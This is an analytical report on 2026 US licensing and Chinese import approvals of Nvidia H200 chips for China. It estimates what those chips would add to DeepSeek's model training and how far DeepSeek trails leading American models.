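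Teter also testified that he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China to confirm that authorised customers were using the H200s it had delivered, and that he could not remember whether the licences required any. Nvidia has a system for tracking its chips, but he said it was not well suited to the Hopper generation. Without its own inspections, the US government would have to rely largely on buyers' assurances that they were complying after delivery.

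### Who received licences

In May, three months after the first licence Nvidia disclosed, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s. It named buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, the online retailer JD.com, and the hardware makers Lenovo and Foxconn (relayed in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Each firm could buy up to 75,000 chips, or about 750,000 in total (The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*). In August the Financial Times put the limit at 100,000 per firm.

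Better evidence came in November, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control law to publish licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Broadband Breakfast reports the exact total as 879,868 chips across 21 applications as of 11 May, including AMD's MI325X, a rival to the H200 that the same rule covers.

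| Company | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | about 608,000 |

These figures fit a limit of 75,000 reasonably well. Alibaba's approval matches it exactly, and Tencent's is twice as large but includes subsidiaries, which may have had their own licences. The Financial Times' higher figure could reflect licences that BIS granted or enlarged after May.

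All four named companies are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The four account for 31% of the approved chips. This suggests that BIS was applying its bar on military users fairly narrowly, which would have helped DeepSeek. It does not by itself mean that BIS broke its rule, which relies on its own definitions of a military user and its own lists of restricted companies, and does not mention the Defense Department's list.

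There are other signs that BIS was lenient. The committee said that every application listed the risk of diversion to another user as "low". Yet Nvidia's applications named two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake companies. The New York Times found that they had empty offices and ties to firms under sanctions. Teter confirmed that Chinese customers had asked Nvidia to use both firms, according to the committee majority, and he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It does matter under the rule, because a transfer from one Chinese company to another faces a presumption of denial.

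Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report by The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 exports. Two of its three sources said he had sometimes done so over other departments' objections. BIS said that licensing decisions involved consultation among several agencies. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought the approvals did not look indiscriminate, since BIS had allowed only about one chip in four. That ratio is weaker evidence of strictness than it sounds, because a cap per buyer would cut the total even if BIS approved every buyer, and applicants could ask for more chips than they expected to get.

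In May the records still listed the chips as "approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). According to TrendForce, Chinese companies had held back from buying the chips after guidance from Beijing. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

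No report on the licences names DeepSeek as a recipient. This does not quite prove that it had none, because most of the approved chips went to companies outside the four in the table and the records stop in May. But the committee, which singled out Alibaba and Tencent in its announcement, would probably have publicised a licence for DeepSeek, as would reporters who had followed the lab since January. BIS most likely never granted one. Even with China's approval, DeepSeek could not lawfully have obtained any chips unless it had its own American licence or was included in the licence of a cloud company renting to it.

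## What Beijing let in after January

Beijing's January 2026 approvals led to no known deliveries for at least four months. In February, a US official said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. In March, a source told Reuters that Chinese authorities had approved sales of the chip, but still none arrived. In May, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the H200 had brought in no revenue from China yet, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country," she said, and she left China out of Nvidia's revenue forecast.

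By then the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, so American permission was no longer the main obstacle. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that China's central government "has not let them" buy because it wanted companies to keep investing in domestic industry, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Kress's doubts were also about imports, which supports his claim that Beijing was blocking purchases but not his account of its motive. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

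The first chips shipped in early summer. On 14 July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to mainland China and Hong Kong, and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). He gave no number, but Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit. H200s for China made up less than 1% of the company's $89 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). That is less than $890 million, or at most 33,000 chips at the $27,000 each that Reuters' sources gave in December.

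### The July scheme

On 8 July, six days before Kessler testified, The Information reported, citing two unnamed people, that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to tell officials how many chips it needed and why. The government was still working out how many to allow, but the total might come to less than 200,000.

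The companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). The permission was for training. For inference, Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors, Reuters reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

The South China Morning Post partly confirmed the story. Feng and two colleagues there had their own source for the plan to let selected companies buy the chip, whose account included Alibaba. For DeepSeek, they relied on The Information. DeepSeek's inclusion in the July plan, like its approval in January, therefore rests on a report from one news organisation citing two sources.

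Reports also differ on how much officials promised. Bloomberg's summary, which The Straits Times carried, says officials told companies that they "will have permission" to buy. Reuters later wrote that the companies "could receive permission". The weaker version fits the rest of the story better, because companies still have to justify their requests and the government has not settled the total, so they don't yet have permission for any particular purchase.

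The July terms were considerably tighter than what Reuters had described in January. The earlier approvals covered more than 400,000 chips for three companies, an average of over 130,000 each. The new total was at most about half as large, and more companies had to share it. If officials split 200,000 chips equally among ten buyers, each would get 20,000. (The January figure was never fully achievable, since the American limits on each buyer would probably have kept the three companies below it.)

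Officials had also changed how they meant to favour Chinese chips. In January they were discussing a quota of domestic purchases. Under the terms reported in July, labs would use Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference where possible. This is easier than a quota for a lab that wants hardware only for training. It also fits the chips' relative performance, since Huawei's Ascend 950DT trails the H200 by less in decode than in training. Chinese labs were already using more local chips for inference, but most still trained on Nvidia's, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*.

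The division between training and running models would be hard to enforce. An H200 bought for training can run a finished model just as well, and no report describes how officials would check. But DeepSeek could have honestly argued under these rules that it needed the chips for training, since that is the work it can't leave to other companies.

It is unclear whether the July scheme replaced the January approvals or set the conditions that officials had left open. The second reading is plausible because the scheme and the approvals involve the same companies, and Reuters had said from the start that terms were coming. If the scheme did set those conditions, they removed at least half of what the approvals had seemed to offer.

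Even the full 200,000 chips would not have been a large supply by industry standards. A single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell processors, according to Bloomberg. If those were B300s, China's entire allowance would have about 22% of that site's 8-bit arithmetic speed.

### The August deliveries

On 18 August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. These are the first deliveries to the mainland reported with both a buyer and a number. A few other technology companies could soon get shipments of a similar size, according to Reuters' summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

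They agree well with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 20,000 chips would bring in $540 million, or 0.6% of the quarter's data-centre revenue. The two figures don't cover exactly the same weeks, but Nvidia sells many chips through server makers such as Lenovo, so a buyer may receive a chip some time after Nvidia has recorded the sale.

Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their licensed chips outside the mainland. Regulators told them they could send H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border, so chips can arrive there without clearing mainland customs. The American licences also covered use in Hong Kong, according to The Jerusalem Post. The territory was a natural choice because more than half of China's chip imports, worth some $124 billion between January and May, pass through it.

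Engineers on the mainland can use computers in Hong Kong over a network, as The Next Web notes. Training suits this arrangement fairly well because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the data centre. The engineers only have to send the data and code, monitor the run and collect the finished parameters. A chip in Hong Kong could therefore be nearly as useful to a lab as one in Hangzhou, if the lab had somewhere to install and power it.

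However, Hong Kong lacks suitable data centres and spare electricity, so installing large numbers of the chips there would be difficult, as Goel (2026) also reported. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts. A company that received 10,000 chips on the mainland and put another 90,000 in Hong Kong would need 63 megawatts there for the chips alone, before cooling and the rest of the servers. Officials in Beijing almost certainly knew about these limits when they told companies to use Hong Kong, which on paper let the companies buy many more chips than they could run.

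The August deliveries did not open the mainland to ordinary trade. In the week before the Financial Times story, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers they could order H200 products again, but each purchase still needed the NDRC's approval. Supply did not limit sales, because Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built mainly for Chinese customers.

In its results of 26 August, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter and assumed that none of it would come from data-centre computing in China. This cautious planning assumption doesn't prove that no more chips would be delivered, but Nvidia would have had reason to tell its investors if it had expected Beijing to release hundreds of thousands of H200s by October.

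### The stockpile in Hong Kong

By the autumn, most of the chips were held up in Hong Kong. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 5 November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there awaiting shipment to the mainland. Three people said China had let some chips in during recent months but had not approved imports in large volumes. One of them said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia, the Hong Kong government and the two ministries involved did not respond to Reuters.

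If Kessler was right in July that very few chips had reached either Hong Kong or the mainland, then nearly all of this stockpile arrived in under four months. The obvious source is the half-million chips Nvidia was holding in August. Reuters does not say who owned the H200s in Hong Kong by November, but most were probably still Nvidia's, or at least not yet paid for. Selling 600,000 H200s at $27,000 each would have brought in about $16 billion. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, which beat its forecast by less than $8 billion, and strong sales of its newer chips could easily account for that.

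By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, though the price includes the server's other parts. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that this was a quote and that nobody had confirmed a buyer paid it. It also cites a procurement result from 21 October in which a university listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That is more than $60,000 per card, over twice what Chinese companies had reportedly agreed to pay in December.

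A year earlier, Washington still barred the H200 from China altogether, so the price then was already that of an unofficial market. It tripled even though sales had become legal, which suggests that demand grew much faster than the small new supply. Nvidia was also telling customers elsewhere to expect server prices to rise by more than 15% from early 2027, so part of the increase may have had nothing to do with Beijing, but a rise of that size can't explain a tripling in China.

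Some buyers were bypassing the official channel. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had moved through intermediaries and indirect routes, but gave no number. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington has not cleared for China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

The reported quantities in the table can't simply be added, because the same chip may be counted first as approved, then as licensed, and later as delivered or stored.

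| Stage | Chips | For whom | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by Beijing, conditions open | over 400,000 in total | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | 28 January | Reuters, in TRT World |
| Approved by Beijing, conditions open | no number | DeepSeek | 30 January | Reuters |
| Licensed by Washington | 879,868, including some from AMD | 21 applications | Records to 11 May, published in November | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
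| Planned by Beijing | perhaps under 200,000 in total | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others | 8 July | The Information, in The Straits Times |
| Delivered to the mainland | about 10,000 each | ByteDance, Tencent | 18 August | Financial Times, in Deccan Chronicle |
| Held by Nvidia | about 500,000 | Mainly Chinese customers | 18 August | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware |
| Delivered to the mainland | about 10,000 each | "Several" internet companies | 5 November | Reuters, in AsiaOne |
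| Stored in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Buyers not named | 5 November | Reuters, in AsiaOne |

The two rows for deliveries probably overlap, since ByteDance and Tencent are likely among the "several" companies Reuters' source mentioned. These two companies' 20,000 chips are 5% of what Beijing approved in January. If "several" means five companies, the total would be 50,000, only a quarter of the July ceiling and far fewer than the number in Hong Kong.

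Nvidia's next forecast, for the quarter ending in January 2027, again assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

### What the reports say about DeepSeek

The January and July reports of permission name DeepSeek, but the reports of delivery do not. In August, the Financial Times did not list it among the recipients. In November, Reuters' source spoke of "major Chinese internet companies", which describes Alibaba much better than DeepSeek, a model developer owned by a hedge fund. Reuters asked DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for comment on that story and none replied, but the request is not evidence that DeepSeek had received any chips.

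No one has reported how many H200s DeepSeek asked for, what reasons it gave, or whether it applied under the July scheme. By late November, DeepSeek had most likely received none through the official channel. A delivery could have gone unreported, though, because Reuters' source did not list the recipients and a small shipment to a private company would not show up in Nvidia's accounts.

DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted for it, because the lab probably had no American licence. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, because the Trump administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (AsiaOne). Being listed would have made a refusal likely, so DeepSeek could still hope for a licence. ByteDance and Tencent already had theirs and could use Beijing's permission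 as soon as it came.

Beijing may also have had its own reasons for putting the internet companies first. The companies run services for hundreds of millions of people and were spending billions of dollars on data centres. In a report reposted by LexisNexis, Reuters took the January approvals as a sign that officials were prioritising the companies' needs.

### Beijing's reasons

China has not published an explanation of its policy on the H200. When Bloomberg asked about the July scheme, an embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, replied that China's position had been consistent and that it opposed "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of economic issues. Reporters and analysts have therefore had to work from what officials did, and have proposed four reasons. Officials may want to keep the chips out to protect domestic chipmakers, guard against security risks and bargain with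 Washington, but may want to let them in because China is short of training capacity.

The best-supported explanation is that Beijing was protecting domestic chipmakers. Lutnick gave this reason in May, and the Financial Times gave it in August for keeping chips off the mainland. It also explains why China declined to buy Nvidia's H20, which Huawei could already match, but let in a few H200s, which no Chinese chip could match. The preference for Chinese chips in inference fits this explanation too, since it reserves for domestic suppliers the work they can do best. In June, Beijing drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres, which would give Chinese chipmakers a large market if it kept foreign chips out.

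A few hundred thousand more H200s would probably have taken few sales from Chinese chipmakers in 2026. An import takes an order from Huawei only if Huawei could have filled it, and a threefold rise in server prices is a sign that Chinese buyers could not get enough chips from anyone. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to close the gap in computing power in the near term. The stronger concern is that labs will become tied to Nvidia's software, which gives Beijing a reason to ration H200s even while Chinese chipmakers can sell every chip they make.

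The order to use Hong Kong fits this motive less well than the Financial Times' account implies. An H200 in Hong Kong can do the same work as one on the mainland, and it makes a lab just as dependent on Nvidia's software. Sending chips there protects Huawei mainly because the territory has too little power and spare data-centre space to run many of them.

Security fears explain Beijing's limits on who could buy the chips better than its limits on how many. Beijing has said that American chips could pose a cybersecurity risk, according to The Straits Times, and the reported plan in January to keep the chips out of sensitive institutions fits that concern. But officials then let ByteDance and Tencent, two of the country's largest internet companies, install 10,000 chips each. Both companies hold so much personal data that they would be poor places to put the H200 if officials thought it contained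 a backdoor. A cap on the total also does little to prevent spying, since one compromised data centre could be enough.

The numbers fit better with a different security worry, that China would depend on a supply Washington could cut off again. Small, separate approvals limit that dependence. Reuters likewise described the stockpile as reflecting Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology. In practice, this motive is hard to tell apart from protecting China's chip industry, because both call for fewer imports and more Chinese chips.

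The idea that Beijing was using the chips as a bargaining tool has the least support. If it were, one would expect Beijing to allow more imports in return for something, but no report links the July scheme or the August deliveries to an American concession. The Information's sources attributed the July decision to soaring demand for AI processors inside China. Washington was certainly being cautious. Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export-control list since October, the longest gap in over a decade, and he accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in talks with China. But that is evidence of how the American side was negotiating. The only evidence about the Chinese side is that approving each purchase separately lets officials speed up or slow down imports whenever they like, which would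 help in a negotiation but is also useful for other reasons. The theory remains possible, since a private understanding between the two governments might leave no public trace.

The shortage of training capacity best explains why Beijing relented. The July scheme was for training and required companies to show that a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post called it a "middle-ground solution" that would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials worried about holding back Chinese developers trying to compete with models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

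But Beijing clearly had a higher priority than easing the shortage. If it had cared most about training, it would not have left 600,000 suitable chips in warehouses near the companies that wanted them. A shipment of 10,000 chips is enough for a serious training run, but well short of the tens of thousands used for the leading models. Beijing seems to have chosen an amount that would keep a company competitive without letting it plan its future around Nvidia.

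Recent orders for an Nvidia chip weaker than the H200 could test this reading. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing lets in cards on that scale, it must care less about protecting Chinese chipmakers than its treatment of the H200 suggests, because domestic suppliers can replace weaker chips most easily.

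## What H200s would add to DeepSeek's training

DeepSeek's papers contain enough figures for a rough estimate of what H200s would do for the lab. Two useful quantities to test are the 10,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received in the summer of 2026 and the 75,000 that Washington was reportedly willing to license to one buyer.

### The $5.6 million training run

The best-documented case is V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then used as the basis for R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the lab trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, using a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Pretraining, in which the model learned to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor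 into a useful assistant, took 5,000.

DeepSeek multiplied that total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million, the figure that became famous in January 2025. This is roughly the cost of renting the chips for the final run. DeepSeek noted that it leaves out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers change one part of a design to see how much it matters. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the hardware. At the reported price of $27,000 each, 2,048 H200s would cost about $55 million, roughly ten times the rental estimate.

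An independent calculation supports DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours, which some observers doubted. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training costs to V3's size and data, and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours. That is close enough to make DeepSeek's number credible for the run it describes, but the calculation doesn't cover what the lab spent on everything else. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took far more GPU-hours (30.84 million) on better chips and performed about as well or worse.

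### The same run on H200s

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 H800s. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H800, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that each chip would do the same amount of work per hour. At that rate, the same pretraining would take 11 days on 10,000 H200s and a day and a half on 75,000.

For later models, one can estimate the work from a standard rule:

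training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. Running a token through the model takes two operations per active parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or 17% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed. (Chips spend part of any run waiting for data, and DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic at higher precision, which is slower.)

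The table applies the same speed to three newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the sizes of V4-Flash and V4-Pro, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the size of their successor.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | On 2,048 H800s | On 10,000 H200s | On 75,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 54 days | 11 days | 1.5 days |
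| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 41 days | 8 days | 1.1 days |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 160 days | 33 days | 4.4 days |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 71 days | 15 days | 1.9 days |

Only the 54-day figure for V3 reflects a real training run. The column for 2,048 H800s is for comparison, and DeepSeek did not necessarily train the later models on such a cluster. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. The larger number applies here because the model has to predict every token during training. The rule ignores the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It therefore probably understates the computation needed to train the newer models, which DeepSeek trained on texts of up to a million tokens.

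### Why real runs scale worse

Training runs in sequential steps. At each step, the chips divide up a batch of text, calculate corrections to the model, combine them and update the model. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash in roughly 447,000 steps, on batches of about 100 million tokens. With 2,048 chips, each would get 49,000 tokens per step, and at V3's speed a step would last about 14 seconds. With 75,000 chips, each would get 1,300 tokens and have less than 0.4 seconds to process them, exchange results with the others and update its part of the model. The exchange doesn't shrink in proportion to the arithmetic, so the chips would spend much of their time waiting.

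DeepSeek could give the chips more to do by using bigger batches. But beyond a certain batch size, adding text barely improves each correction to the model's weights, so the model needs more text in total to learn the same amount. Long sequences also make it harder to divide a batch among many chips. For roughly the last quarter of V4.1-Flash's pretraining, DeepSeek used sequences of up to a million tokens. A batch holds only about 100 sequences of that length, so with 75,000 chips, each sequence would have to be split among 750 chips.

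Breakdowns also become more frequent in larger clusters. If a chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 2,048 would lose one about every 21 hours, and a cluster of 75,000 about every 35 minutes. Unless the software can keep training without the failed chip, each failure sends the whole run back to its last saved state.

Training can go wrong even when the hardware works. DeepSeek had no such trouble with V3, but V4 had repeated "loss spikes", sudden jumps in the model's error. Returning to an earlier state helped only until the spikes came back. DeepSeek eventually found two fixes, but said it did not fully understand why they worked. One of them slows training by about 20% while it is switched on. More chips would have let DeepSeek test possible fixes sooner, but would not have prevented the spikes.

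The H200's other improvements would recover some of these losses. Its links are more than twice as fast as the H800's, and it has 76% more memory. But those links only connect chips within a server or a small group of servers. A cluster of 10,000 chips also depends on the network between servers, which DeepSeek would have to buy and build separately. Faster links would also save less time because DeepSeek's software for V3 already ran nearly all communication at the same time as computation. A run on 10,000 H200s might reasonably come within a few days of the table's estimates. The figures for 75,000 are best read as a limit that no real run would reach.

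### Where the extra capacity would go

A lab with five times as many chips will usually train a bigger model rather than train the same model five times as fast. When DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, it called the model the smallest of a new family and said that a V4.1-Pro would follow. V4.1-Pro was still not on DeepSeek's release list in mid-November. If it is larger than V4.1-Flash by the same ratio of active parameters as V4-Pro was to V4-Flash, it would have about 60 billion active parameters. Pretraining it on the same 45 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 55 days on 10,000 H200s, which is almost exactly how long V3 took on 2,048 H800s.

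Reinforcement learning would use more of the added computing power. In this part of post-training, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Post-training took 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours. DeepSeek has since expanded this stage greatly and reports that V4.1-Flash kept improving on programming tests as reinforcement learning continued. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult tasks that models carry out by typing computer commands, V4.1-Flash solved 31.2%, compared with 7.0% for V4-Flash.

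The H200 suits reinforcement learning particularly well. Generating the attempts is decode, which benefits from the H200's extra memory bandwidth (43% more than the H800's), and updating the model is training, which needs the chip's full arithmetic speed. DeepSeek switches between the two on the same chips, so a chip that is good at only one, such as the H20, would slow it down. Reinforcement learning also needs many ordinary processors to run the programs that the model writes and tests. DeepSeek reports running millions of these test environments at once, with more than 2,500 on a single machine. To use a large delivery of H200s, it would therefore also need more conventional servers, which are easier to buy.

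DeepSeek also runs experiments that never reach the public. For V4.1-Flash, it tried three ways of assigning work during reinforcement learning. The first made training erratic, and the second kept stalling. In the last stage of post-training, the model learned from more than 40 other models, which DeepSeek also had to train. A budget that covers only the final pretraining run excludes these experiments and the additional training.

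Experiments may be the best use of new chips, because separate runs can happen at the same time. With 10,000 H200s, DeepSeek could run almost five V3-sized projects at once, and with 75,000 it could run 36. None would finish sooner than V3 did, but the lab could test several designs in the time it now takes to test one.

### How DeepSeek economises

DeepSeek keeps its training costs down mainly in three ways. The most important is the mixture of experts. Most layers of a large model contain blocks of parameters that normally process every token. DeepSeek splits each block into many smaller "experts" and trains a router to choose a few for each token. In V4-Pro, the router picks 6 out of 384, and another expert processes every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, so it needs about 3% of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size.

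Using only some of a model's experts for each token saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have to store every expert. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure for training, V4-Pro would fill 320 H800s before processing any text, but only 182 H200s. DeepSeek's compact number formats reduce both figures. Even so, the extra memory makes the H200 more useful to a lab that builds very large models with few active parameters than you would expect from its arithmetic scores alone.

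DeepSeek also compresses attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. An ordinary model stores a long entry for each past token and reads every entry each time it generates a new token. V3 shortens each entry, and V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some V4 layers merge entries in groups of 4 and use only the most relevant results, while others merge 128 at a time and use all the results. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that the earlier V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for stored entries. V4.1-Flash cuts the main part of this store to 890 bytes per token, so for a million tokens that part fills less than one of the H200's 141 gigabytes.

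The last saving comes from shorter numbers. DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which Hopper chips multiply twice as fast as 16-bit ones. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that this worked for such a large model. V4 stores its experts as 4-bit numbers. On an H200 that saves memory but no time, because Hopper chips have no native 4-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek would need newer hardware to benefit fully.

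These savings make each added chip more valuable, because DeepSeek can do more training with it. They would reduce DeepSeek's demand for chips only if it had a fixed target, such as matching V3, and a lab trying to keep up with its competitors doesn't have a fixed target. Pretraining V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as pretraining V3, despite all the improvements in between.

V4.1-Flash shows roughly how large this effect could be. DeepSeek considers it comparable to V4-Pro before post-training, though it took less than half as many operations to pretrain. If that is right, 10,000 H200s using the newer method would match about 22,000 using the older one. The comparison is somewhat generous to V4.1-Flash, because V4-Pro scores higher on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks in DeepSeek's own table and leads by 55.2% to 42.3% on a test of factual recall. The smaller V4.1-Flash does better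 mainly at programming, and DeepSeek reports that it also predicts unseen technical text more accurately.

### What Liang has said about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has complained about chip supply since before the lab became famous. In a 2024 remark quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

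In July 2026, Liang told investors that China's AI industry trailed America's by 6 to 18 months, mainly because of limited computing power, not a lack of talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. He also said DeepSeek had only enough computing power for models of roughly ten billion parameters, and that anything larger would take far more than it could get, the Taiwanese site TechNews reported in *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) ("DeepSeek's founder says Huawei could replace Nvidia within a year and only computing power separates China from the US").

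That can't be literally true, since V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Liang was probably talking about active parameters, of which V4-Flash has 13 billion and V4.1-Flash has 16 billion, which fits his description well. V4-Pro has 49 billion, and DeepSeek announced in September that it was phasing the model out and sending its users to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. DeepSeek cited V4.1-Flash's performance, speed and cost, but a lab short of chips would also have good reason to serve the smaller model.

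Liang had some motive to blame chips, since he was raising money and the explanation reflects well on his researchers. But he apparently did not intend his remarks to become public. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) drew on a transcript of them, and DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after posts about them spread online (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). He had also given nearly the same diagnosis in 2024, when DeepSeek was relying on its parent company's money. He did expect some relief, telling investors that Huawei might start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

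The size of DeepSeek's fleet is harder to establish. The 2,048 H800s are a minimum for 2024, and the estimates above give a rough minimum for 2026. Pretraining V4-Pro and V4-Flash would together have taken about 9.9 million GPU-hours at V3's speed. If DeepSeek did all of it in the 144 days between releasing V3.2 and previewing V4, it would have needed about 2,900 Hopper chips. The whole fleet must be considerably larger, because the lab was also running experiments, reinforcement learning and a popular chatbot. Still, the low figure suggests that DeepSeek uses most of its chips for work other than pretraining its published models.

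### How far behind DeepSeek is

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, made the most careful measurement. It evaluated V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. NIST, the US standards agency, had announced an earlier evaluation that also found DeepSeek's models behind.

CAISI used a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty from which models solved which tasks. A model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds. On a task that V4-Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months,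 CAISI compared V4-Pro with earlier American models and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own estimate, in the V4 paper, was lower. It judged from standard reasoning benchmarks that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the frontier. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's full set of reported results would imply a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference, as the table shows.

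| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

V4-Pro nearly keeps up on well-known public tests but falls far behind on the last three. PortBench and this part of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, so developers can't tune their models to them, even by accident. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the outcome, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore better than DeepSeek's estimate of three to six.

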